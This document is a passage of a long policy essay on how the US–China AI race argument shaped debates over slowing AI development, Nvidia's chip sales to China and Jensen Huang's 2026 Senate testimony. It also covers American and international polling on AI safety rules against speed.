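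Altman and Amodei took the warning to the UN Security Council on 23 September, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (AP, September 2026). For years, chief executives had cited foreign competition to national audiences. At the Council they addressed the governments of the competing countries together, the only audience that could act on the international part of the problem.

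### "Whoever wins AI wins"

President Trump said no to the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", a remark Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

In 2025 OpenAI cited China when it asked to be spared rules, and Trump gave the same reason for his order against state laws. In September 2026 the companies asked for a limit, and the president refused, citing the race. He justified not acting on a danger with an explanation the industry had often used.

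Some of the companies' earlier statements made Trump's refusal easier to defend. OpenAI had told the White House in 2025 that the American lead was "not wide", and someone who believed that would be reluctant to give up a year. A slowdown is safe for the United States only if its lead is longer than the delay, or if chip controls and the protection of models slow China by a similar amount. Alberto thought China was far enough behind for the plan to leave Western dominance intact, but Abiri's figures on the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models suggest otherwise. The disagreement between Trump and Amodei could therefore depend on the length of the lead, which is measurable, but neither said how long he thought it was.

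Chinese commentators weren't persuaded either. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". They have grounds for reading it that way, because the plan combines an invitation to coordinate with tighter chip controls. Amodei could reply that no American government would agree to slow down without the controls.

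Trump's actions were less absolute than his words. On 29 September he signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. AP describes it as voluntary, relying largely on measures such as internal and external auditors, and leaving room for later regulation. Trump called this kind of arrangement "self-policing". In effect, he had agreed to a version of Amodei's first step but left out the limits on pace.

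He also adopted a small part of the third. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue their dialogue, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). The reporting channel does not require either side to slow down. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Dugan reports that the administration also dismissed the idea of a US-led global body to set safety standards, which executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had supported.

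The race claim may have decided which requests the government granted. The government agreed to measures that don't affect the speed of development and refused the one that would slow it. It may also have had other reasons. AP notes that Trump sees the industry as an engine of the stock market, and a president concerned only with share prices might have made the same choices.

### Too grave for the excuse, or a different request?

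Scott and Lyman's rule that an account fails when the event is too serious for it would predict that companies could no longer point to the race after July. The record fits that prediction only loosely. OpenAI did not include competition among the causes it published for the break-in, so no audience had the chance to reject it as an excuse. The company may have left competition out because it expected audiences to reject it, or because competition did not explain what had happened, and its public statements don't show which.

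Amodei himself wrote that the event hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. It was serious because of what it suggested about stronger systems. People could still cite the race in good conscience if they judged the event by its damage, but not if they judged it as a forecast. This makes the rule less useful for prediction, because an audience decides how serious an event is before it decides whether an explanation is adequate.

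The other possibility is that the companies kept the claim and changed what they asked for. Their statements support this fairly well.

| Speaker | What he or they said about rivals | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on 2028 | China's Communist Party could catch up with American help | Keep the democratic lead in computing power |
| Altman, to staff, September 2026 | Competitors may not want to coordinate | OpenAI is open to slowing down |
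| Amodei, September 2026 | Commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom | Common limits, then talks with authoritarian governments |
| Trump, September 2026 | Whoever wins AI wins | No slowdown |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Authoritarian states must not build AI first | A law that slows development without stopping it |

Anthropic's June proposal is the best evidence that the request began to change before the harm, but the incident probably made the request more urgent. Between July and September, it changed from building tools for a possible slowdown to slowing down, and Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons. The other, that AI is speeding up AI research, would have applied without the incident.

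In November, Amodei turned the request into an outline for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed requirements for risk assessment, testing, audits, and embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully automating its own improvement, and a more general power to pace the frontier. Anthropic had by then begun working with outside evaluators. He also wrote that by a "race to the top" he had never meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", which is almost exactly the race claim that companies use to justify themselves. Amodei wants people to credit Anthropic for the example it sets, but he admitted that the example works better when the company is in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up everyone else.

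In the same essay, he still relies on the race to argue against a halt. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason was that authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He added that people would lose great benefits, that he believed AI could be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He answers people who want a complete halt by arguing that China would not halt, and he answers a government that wants no limit by arguing that companies cannot restrain themselves alone.

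By December, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a new group called Irreplaceable had begun a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Some Republicans had joined Democrats in proposing to slow the industry, AP reports, but it remained unclear how much oversight the companies would accept. The new Congress will be able to ask them under oath. Executives who say they want a slowdown but not a stop will have to say how much slower they are willing to go while China is still in the race.

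## Nvidia's argument for selling chips to China

Amodei's plan for slowing AI down depends partly on keeping advanced chips out of China. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, used the AI race with China to argue for selling them there. When OpenAI asked for relief from a rule, it said the rule would help China. Huang had a harder case to make, because he had to explain how supplying a rival would keep it behind.

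### Two policies from one premise

In May 2025 Huang said that US export controls had failed, according to Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu* (in Slovak). Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent since the start of Joe Biden's presidency. Huang said that the ban on advanced chips had driven Chinese companies to domestic suppliers and encouraged Beijing to invest heavily in its own supply chain. That July an Nvidia spokesperson defended Huang's trip to China by saying that "America wins when U.S. technology sets the global standard", quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Ask Nvidia CEO to Uphold US Export Controls During China Trip* (2025).

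Huang later gave a fuller version of this argument in a statement to House committees, which CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* reproduces. He argued that limits on American suppliers can give companies such as Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom equipment and chips, a protected home market where they can grow and develop competing standards. They can then extend China's influence abroad, as he believes happened with 5G phone networks. But he said national security should set the boundaries for sales, and America should get the newest chips first and in larger numbers than anyone else.

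Brad Smith of Microsoft had used the 5G example at the Senate Commerce hearing in May 2025. He told senators that "whoever gets there first will be difficult to supplant", TimesLIVE reports. Smith meant adoption in the rest of the world, and Huang extended the argument to China itself. One can accept Smith's claim and reject Huang's, because a chip sold to a friendly country can keep Huawei out of that market without adding to China's computing power, provided the chip stays there.

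Opponents also started from the premise that America must stay ahead. The day before that hearing, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told a House subcommittee that access to advanced chips was America's "biggest advantage" over China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025). She thought the controls had worked well despite imperfect enforcement. In House testimony, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, called China's lack of advanced chips and its inability to make them at scale the "central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States (FDD, 2026).

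Much of the disagreement is about what holds Chinese chipmakers back. If they mainly lack customers, American sales would slow them by taking customers away. If they mainly lack the ability to manufacture, those sales would do little to slow them and would give Chinese AI developers chips they could not otherwise get.

Huang also gave two justifications that are hard to reconcile. He told reporters in December 2025 that restrictions had not slowed China's progress, which amounts to a denial of injury, since a sale does no harm if the buyer can manage without it. He also claimed that selling would strengthen America, partly by keeping the world on American technology. The first justification works best if Chinese chips are good substitutes, and the second if they are not. They could both hold if Chinese chips are good enough to fall back on but not good enough for anyone to choose freely,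 but that is a narrow range. Huang made this harder to argue by telling the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was "going to win the AI race", though FDD notes that he soon revised this to China being "nanoseconds behind".

### What the White House granted

The Trump administration accepted the argument in parts, beginning with Smith's version, about other countries, while it was tightening limits on sales to China. In April 2025 it imposed licensing requirements on chips that Nvidia and AMD had designed for China to comply with earlier limits, including Nvidia's H20. A month later it moved to rescind the diffusion rule, a Biden-era regulation on access to AI chips around the world that was about to take effect. Ted Cruz, Lisa Su of AMD and Sam Altman applauded that decision at the Commerce hearing, and Cruz said the rule would have "crippled" American companies' ability to sell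 AI abroad.

The U.S. government moved toward Huang's position in August 2025, when it announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell chips in China if they gave it 15 percent of the revenue, according to The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025). In December it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, and in January 2026 it formally allowed those sales, with conditions. The Commerce Department considers licenses case by case.

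David Sacks of the White House presented Nvidia's reason as the administration's own. The Indian Express' *China has not yet received any Nvidia H200 chips, US official says* reports the administration's view that exports discourage Huawei and other Chinese competitors from redoubling their efforts to catch up. By repeating the explanation and granting the sales, the White House showed two of the three signs of acceptance. It may also have had other reasons to grant them. The 15 percent share raised money for the government and had nothing to do with who would win the race. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Trump had turned export controls into a bargaining chip in negotiations with China.

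Very few H200s reached China. In February 2026 a Commerce official told the House that, as far as he knew, none had. Lau and colleagues report that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but that none had shipped by then. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export controls at Commerce, said shipments had begun but were "very few", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. Nvidia later stopped selling the H200 to China, but it still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

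Beijing caused part of the delay. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China*, the Chinese government told its technology companies to pause H200 purchases and then limited purchases to "special circumstances" because it wanted the companies to support domestic chipmakers. This complicates Huang's argument, which assumes that Chinese companies will depend on American chips if America lets them. If Beijing insists on self-sufficiency, it can refuse the chips or buy only as many as it needs while Huawei catches up.

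### Resistance in Congress

Huang met Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee behind closed doors on 3 December 2025. Mike Rounds of South Dakota called it a "very healthy discussion". John Kennedy of Louisiana stayed away and told reporters he did not consider Huang an "objective, credible source" on chip sales to China, because Huang was rich and wanted to be richer. Kennedy said this nearly a year before the scandal in which Huang lost his job for 11 days.

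With White House backing, Nvidia successfully lobbied that year to have the GAIN AI Act removed from the annual defense bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act would have given American companies first claim on advanced chips. Huang had told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", but he called the act, which would have required something similar, "detrimental" to the United States.

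Opposition grew in 2026. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over chip exports. By June the Senate had also passed a bill, sponsored by Rounds, to reward people who report chip smuggling.

Senators at the Banking Committee's hearing on 11 June disagreed little about the race itself. Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican chairman, said that the country could not afford to let China gain a technological edge. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat, asked how worried policymakers should be about advanced chips reaching China. "I think, very worried," answered David Feith, a former National Security Council official, according to IANS. Feith endorsed the AI Overwatch Act; the Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling; and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking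 equipment to China. Several Republicans warned that excessive restrictions on American companies could help Chinese competitors, which is a general version of Nvidia's argument. Warren alleged that Nvidia had won looser controls through donations and access to Trump.

The Senate added the AI Overwatch text to its defense bill in July. In September Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to have that text removed and the Chip Security Act changed, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, which cites Politico. They again argued that broad restrictions would speed up China's own chip development.

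### The hearing of 3 December 2026

In late October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that bought Nvidia chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Huang. Huang acknowledged an affair with her but said he had not believed she was a spy, and Beijing called the espionage allegations unfounded. Investigators were already examining whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, which the company denies. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump intervened.

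Ten days later he testified in public to the Banking Committee. He acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who was diverting them. The first of his two excuses was that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). This is a plea of defeasibility, since he claimed not to have understood something that would have made him more careful. He supported it by recalling that Nvidia began as a video game company.

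His second excuse was that the supply chain was too complex for any company to stop smuggling alone. He said the chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer" and that industry and government had to work together to prevent it. This excuse spreads the responsibility among buyers and the state.

Senators found Huang's first excuse unreasonable in Scott and Lyman's sense. Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama, told reporters that his mistakes came from arrogance, not naivety, and that not knowing his geopolitical role "doesn't square" with making such a powerful product. Nvidia's own race claim weakened this excuse. The company had argued in 2025 that its sales would help decide whether the world ran on American or Chinese technology, so it could hardly say that it had overlooked geopolitics. But Huang said he now saw more clearly the methods China and others might use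 to obtain restricted chips, and a person can think hard about competition with Huawei without thinking about smugglers.

Huang's second excuse was that knowing his customers' customers was harder. Dave McCormick, a Republican from Pennsylvania, responded, "Were you even trying?" Nvidia had in fact put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, after getting the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia also announced that overseas firms renting out its chips would have to use software that can track where the chips are. An industry group that included Nvidia had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The new software does not prove that Nvidia could have stopped the smuggling, but it weakens the claim that the company could have done little more.

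Huang also repeated the race claim to Britt, saying that cutting off China would "immediately concede 40-50-60% of the world to China" (Alabama Public Radio, *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He used this claim to justify legal sales, while his two excuses were about illegal ones.

By then many senators had stopped trusting him on either subject. Warren read back his November 2025 statement that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips, which he made five months after the company blacklisted Megaspeed. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports Huang's answer that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, recalled Huang personally telling committee members that smuggling was not an issue, and said he now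 did not believe "a single word". Kennedy questioned Huang's judgment in his relationship with the Megaspeed executive, asking whether her interest in him had raised any red flags. Huang said it had not. Jim Banks of Indiana, who wrote the GAIN AI Act, asked why Huang now seemed to favor an idea he had paid lobbyists to defeat. Huang said he did not recall calling the bill detrimental.

### The speaker and the standard

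The senators were angry, but they did not object to the idea of a race. Scott opened the hearing by saying that "Losing this race is not an option" and added that profit would never come before patriotism (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The day before, after Huang and Nvidia's general counsel testified in private to two House committees, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said that Nvidia's disregard for national security "endangered America's lead in the AI race". Nvidia had defended its sales as a way to protect that lead, and Moolenaar used the same standard to condemn the company.

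An audience can therefore agree with a speaker about what matters and still conclude that the speaker's conduct did not serve it. Rejecting an account on these grounds may even strengthen the standard used to judge it. The importance of the race gave Scott a reason to ask whether Nvidia could be trusted without "perpetual oversight".

Two Democrats came closer to criticizing the standard itself. Ruben Gallego of Arizona said that Huang's ideology of dominating the AI industry had made him careless with controls. Warren wanted to rein in AI development generally, and argued that Americans of any view would object to China's military using their technology, an objection that doesn't depend on there being a race.

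### Smuggling or credibility?

It is hard to tell whether the diverted chips or Huang's lost credibility did more to undermine his account, because each made the other more damaging. His most damaging statement was that there had been no diversion, because chips later turned up in China. The order of events helps a little. A letter to three committee chairmen asked for a hearing on large-scale smuggling in August 2025, and a Commerce official confirmed in February 2026 that smuggling was going on. The Senate's defense bill already included all three export measures when the scandal broke. Most of the Senate's support for them therefore came from concern about China's access to chips, through both smuggling and legal sales, while Huang was still in good standing at the White House.

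The scandal probably mattered more at the last stage. The House had passed a defense bill without similar provisions, and in November sponsors of the three measures cited Nvidia's troubles when they pressed to have them included. But the Democrats had just won both chambers, which also strengthened the measures' supporters. Huang's Senate testimony cannot explain Scott's decision to add the measures, since Eastland reports that he approved it shortly before the hearing began.

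Neither the smuggling nor the scandal tested Huang's claim that legal sales would keep China dependent. The smuggling does count against his view that restrictions had made no difference, because buyers with a good domestic substitute would have little reason to pay smugglers. But it also shows that chips get past the controls, and someone who shares Huang's view could argue that Americans should earn that money openly.

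The administration had not withdrawn its support for Huang. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that no further restrictions on Nvidia's exports to China were needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), although Commerce had just tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centers. On 4 December the final defense bill had not yet been published or passed. According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Trump already opposed selling those chips. Such a ban could still allow the H200 sales that Huang had won, though the version first introduced in the House would give Congress 30 days to block certain licenses.

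## How the public judges the race claim

Officials were the main audience in the cases so far, and nearly all of them took the race for granted, even when they refused what a company wanted. Ordinary citizens usually judge race claims only when a pollster asks. Poll results can be confusing because people may hold any of three attitudes without the others. They may believe that the United States and China are racing to develop AI, want the United States to win, or accept the race as a reason to do without safeguards. A company that seeks relief from a rule needs people to hold the third attitude, and polls suggest that most Americans don't.

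### Believing in the race and wanting to win it

Pollsters seldom ask whether there is a race, but some ask who leads it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 US adults, taken from 22 to 28 June 2026. In it, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% named the United States, 18% put the two about level and 33% weren't sure. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026), an article about an international poll published the same month, reports that people abroad also saw China as the leader. These beliefs make the race claim easier to believe. Few Americans would be baffled to hear that their country might lose to China, as people are when Scott and Lyman's millionaire calls himself a failure.

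Fewer than half of the people in the Pew survey (43%) called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it mattered little or not at all. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43% against 30%) but less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (34% against 54%). Each party's figures include people who lean toward it. Views on the importance of leadership differed more by age than by party, with 56% of people aged 65 and over calling it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

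RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* compares public concern about keeping an edge over China with the opening of the White House's AI Action Plan, and describes the public and policy as in sync, "at least for now". They agree on the goal, but that doesn't show the public wants the plan's methods, some of which loosen rules. RAND also notes that a third of American adults report using TikTok and that DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in the country, so even the wish to beat China may not guide people's own choices.

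Two surveys followed the break-ins of summer 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults conducted from 16 to 18 September. Most said that the United States must develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted development to slow down. Very few wanted it to stop. These views are consistent for someone who thinks that the United States has a lead to spare or that China would slow down too. Amodei had argued that month that the United States could pace development without losing its lead. Many respondents may not have considered the two questions together.

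The second survey reached 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September through a panel recruited by random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Republicans gave competition more weight than Democrats did.

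One respondent, Stephanie Stewart, a junior-high science teacher in Utah, rejected the race claim for reasons that fit Scott and Lyman's analysis. She said she didn't understand why Americans couldn't be more humane about AI than to say, "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it." She accepted that China was developing AI but denied that Americans therefore had to do the same.

These polls can't establish whether the break-ins changed people's minds about the race, because their questions differed. Pew's June question was about being the world's leader, and the September survey's was about competing with China.

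### Safety rules against speed

Asking people to rate priorities lets them call everything important, so some pollsters make them choose instead, though the wording of that choice varies a great deal. In 2025 Gallup asked about rules and speed without mentioning China (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Its partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank that promotes American competitiveness in technology and so had no obvious interest in a result favoring caution. Change Research, a polling firm that works largely for Democratic and progressive clients, did mention China in its question (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

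The table compares these two surveys with three others. America's New Majority Project, a conservative pollster founded by former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, asked the same question before and after raising the threat of China. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports a poll by Axios and Harris. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules.

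| Source | When and whom | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | 2025, US adults | Keep safety and data security rules at the cost of slower development, or develop as quickly as possible with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% speed |
| The Daily Beast | 2025, US public | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or rush and risk mistakes | 77% get it right, 23% speed |
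| America's New Majority Project | 2024, US voters | Limit AI development, or let Americans develop it as quickly as possible, asked again after raising the threat of Chinese leadership | Speed rose 14 points to 33%; 50% still wanted limits |
| Swartz | 3–7 April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if that might cede the lead to China, or lighter ones | A majority for stricter rules |
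| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |

The Axios and Harris question makes caution the easy answer, because few people will say they want a company to rush and make mistakes. Gallup's wording is fairer because it gives a drawback for each option, but the only drawback of keeping the rules is delay. Change Research gave a more serious one, the loss of the American lead, and a majority still chose stricter rules. Even then, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, though they were less favorable than Democrats or independents.

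America's New Majority Project found the best sign that mentioning China changes people's views. Voters' support for rapid development rose from 19% to 33% after they heard about the threat from China, which is a large change for one added consideration. But the same people answered both before and after, so some may have guessed which answer the pollster wanted. Even after hearing about the threat, more voters wanted limits than speed.

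Poll answers also depend on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute's "no regulation" option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users, which made it easy to reject. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight differently worded questions. The institute's questions about data centers show the effect more clearly. Given a choice between a local data center with no AI-specific rules and none at all, 57% wanted a ban. When the data center came with safety requirements, only 38% did. A poll that offers only a ban or no rules will therefore exaggerate opposition to AI. If the choice is between no rules and strict ones, the results will reveal little about how strict people want the rules to be.

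A sponsor's interests can also shape what a poll compares. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) covers a March 2026 poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents actors, musicians and writers who want copyright protection from AI companies. More respondents supported copyright and guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology.

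### Convincing arguments that don't change the answer

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in online panels between 30 July and 7 August 2025. One proposal would require the government or an independent tester to approve AI programs before they are used for decisions such as loans, hiring and medical coverage. Respondents rated five arguments for the proposal and five against it before giving their verdict.

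One opposing argument was that so much caution "will hurt innovation" and deprive the country of many of AI's benefits. Although 60% of respondents found it convincing, 79% went on to favor the proposal. Among Republicans, 65% found it convincing and 84% favored testing. Respondents were easily convinced. Every argument on either side convinced at least 59% of them, and the supporting arguments convinced 77% to 84%.

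The same survey included something closer to a real race claim. It asked about an international treaty to ban weapons that can fire without a human decision, and one opposing argument was that countries that refused to sign, or cheated, would gain an advantage. The argument ended with "We should not tie our arm behind our back." Again 60% found the argument convincing, but 74% still wanted the United States to work for the treaty, which means many people found the argument convincing and supported the treaty anyway. The race may explain only part of the argument's appeal, because it also included the claim that AI weapons would be more accurate and keep soldiers safer.

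Competition was more persuasive as an argument for rules. The statement that AI corporations "cut corners on safety testing" to beat competitors to market, and that caution was worth some lost innovation, convinced 84% of respondents and 86% of Republicans. A company that tells the public about pressure from its rivals may give people a reason to regulate it.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of a race claim by showing it to some people at random, withholding it from others, and then asking both groups about regulating AI. The closest study found is *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019). Some respondents read a short article in which a National Security Council official said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could increase the risk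 of catastrophic war, or a similar warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking that appealed to common humanity. A control group read no article.

All respondents then said whether the country should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China. The nationalist article hardly changed the answers. Musk's warning cut agreement with military investment by 27%, but Hawking's did little, so the effect may have come from Musk or the particular wording rather than the idea of a dangerous race. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and many people saw no conflict between arming against China and cooperating with it.

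The experiment is old, and it measured views on military spending and diplomacy rather than safety rules. The nationalist article may also have failed because respondents already knew its argument, and the race claim was far more familiar by 2026 than in 2019.

### Other countries

In December 2025, a larger experiment compared support for safety and innovation in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people pairs of invented regulatory proposals. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers used participants' choices to work out how much each feature mattered.

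People chose safety-focused proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-focused ones. The gap was widest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. In China the gap was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.072). No proposal mentioned a rival, so the results show what people prefer when no one has cited the race.

People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules to national ones, whereas Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. When companies use the race as an excuse, the implied remedy is rules that bind everyone. The American and Chinese governments would have to agree on such rules, but their publics are the least keen on them. Still, 55% of American voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey favored coordinating safety standards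 with allies.

### Preemption and the November 2026 elections

The patchwork argument for preemption has little public support in the AI Policy Institute's June poll. Only 16% of likely voters, and 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI. Another 20% of likely voters would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and half would let them regulate until Congress passes a federal law. The institute combines the last two groups to report that 70% want states to keep some authority. It would be as fair to combine those who would bar state regulation with those who would allow it until Congress acts, and report that 66% accept that states might eventually lose this authority. The half who would let states regulate until Congress acts hold a position similar to Senator Blackburn's in 2025, that Congress had to act before it took power from the states.

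That opinion is hard to link to the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium, which came a year before this poll and followed pressure from governors. The November 2026 elections are a better test because many voters cared about AI by then. Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice.

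Leading the Future, a political funding network with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal AI rules and spent at least $54 million. Public First, a rival network that Anthropic backs, wanted stricter rules and spent more than $63 million. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of the 41 were in safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side AI and cryptocurrency groups supported lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. Because cryptocurrency groups also funded that side, the losses are an imprecise measure of AI's unpopularity.

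Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the industry's largest general-election bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won seats in the House. But Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, lost a Democratic primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, even though Public First spent $15 million to support him.

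Data centers probably mattered more to voters than safety rules. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says that opposition to them helped shape key races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used voters' unease about the facilities to defeat Republican incumbents. Democrats also benefited from a national wave, so some of these candidates might have won without mentioning AI. The opposition bears indirectly on the race claim, because OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that without faster permits for data centers, investment would flow to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party. Voters who opposed a nearby data center were rejecting what OpenAI had used the race to justify, perhaps without ever having heard that argument.

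The industry's groups noticed the public mood before election day. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes them changing tactics after a backlash from both parties. After the election, Greg Casar, chair of the House progressive caucus, called for protection from "AI billionaires" to be a top priority of the new majority. Trahan replaced preemption with a federal floor in her bill, though her party's victory had also given her more bargaining power. Public opinion had less visible effect on the White House. Trump refused a slowdown in September, when 64% of adults said AI was moving too fast.

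### Why officials might accept a claim that most voters refuse

One explanation is that officials hear the claim as a matter of survival. Abiri argues that when policymakers treat leadership in AI as national security, they turn choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions about national survival. A senator just out of a classified briefing may feel that the choice between speed and safety has already been made, while a person answering a poll weighs the two with nothing at stake.

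Officials may also differ from voters because they come from a different part of society. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety over innovation less strongly than others. In Pew's survey, half of Americans with a bachelor's degree called leading in AI extremely or very important, compared with 39% of those without one. But the elite respondents in the seven-country study were also more supportive of government authority over companies, and in the Maryland survey 93% of people with postgraduate degrees favored testing AI before use, compared with 75% of those with no more than a high school education. More educated people seem to care more about the race without being more opposed to rules.

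Officials may also be blamed more for passing a strict AI law than for passing none. If China overtook the United States after Congress passed such a law, opponents could name everyone who had voted for it. When an AI system does harm because no rule existed, the company that built it is easier to blame than the legislators who did nothing. An official with this in mind could accept the race claim while privately thinking it exaggerated.

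Party explains some of the rest, since Republican officials answer first to Republican voters, who care more than other voters about leading. But it doesn't explain why those officials resist rules that the same voters support. In June 2026 David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, warned that "an FDA for AI", which would require approval before release as for new drugs, could lose the race to China. In an AI Policy Institute poll that month, 68% of likely voters and 66% of Republicans preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs to a light touch.

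Critics of the industry prefer to attribute continued resistance to campaign money. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project accused Leading the Future of trying to "intimidate" lawmakers out of supporting AI safety. Intimidation can work even if the group usually loses, as long as legislators fear being targeted as Bores was. But by 2026 Public First was spending as much on the other side, so money alone can't account for the resistance.

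Voters also had no clear way to punish an official who ignored them. In the September survey, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but only 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue. Another 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party.

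## How an accepted race claim shapes later policy

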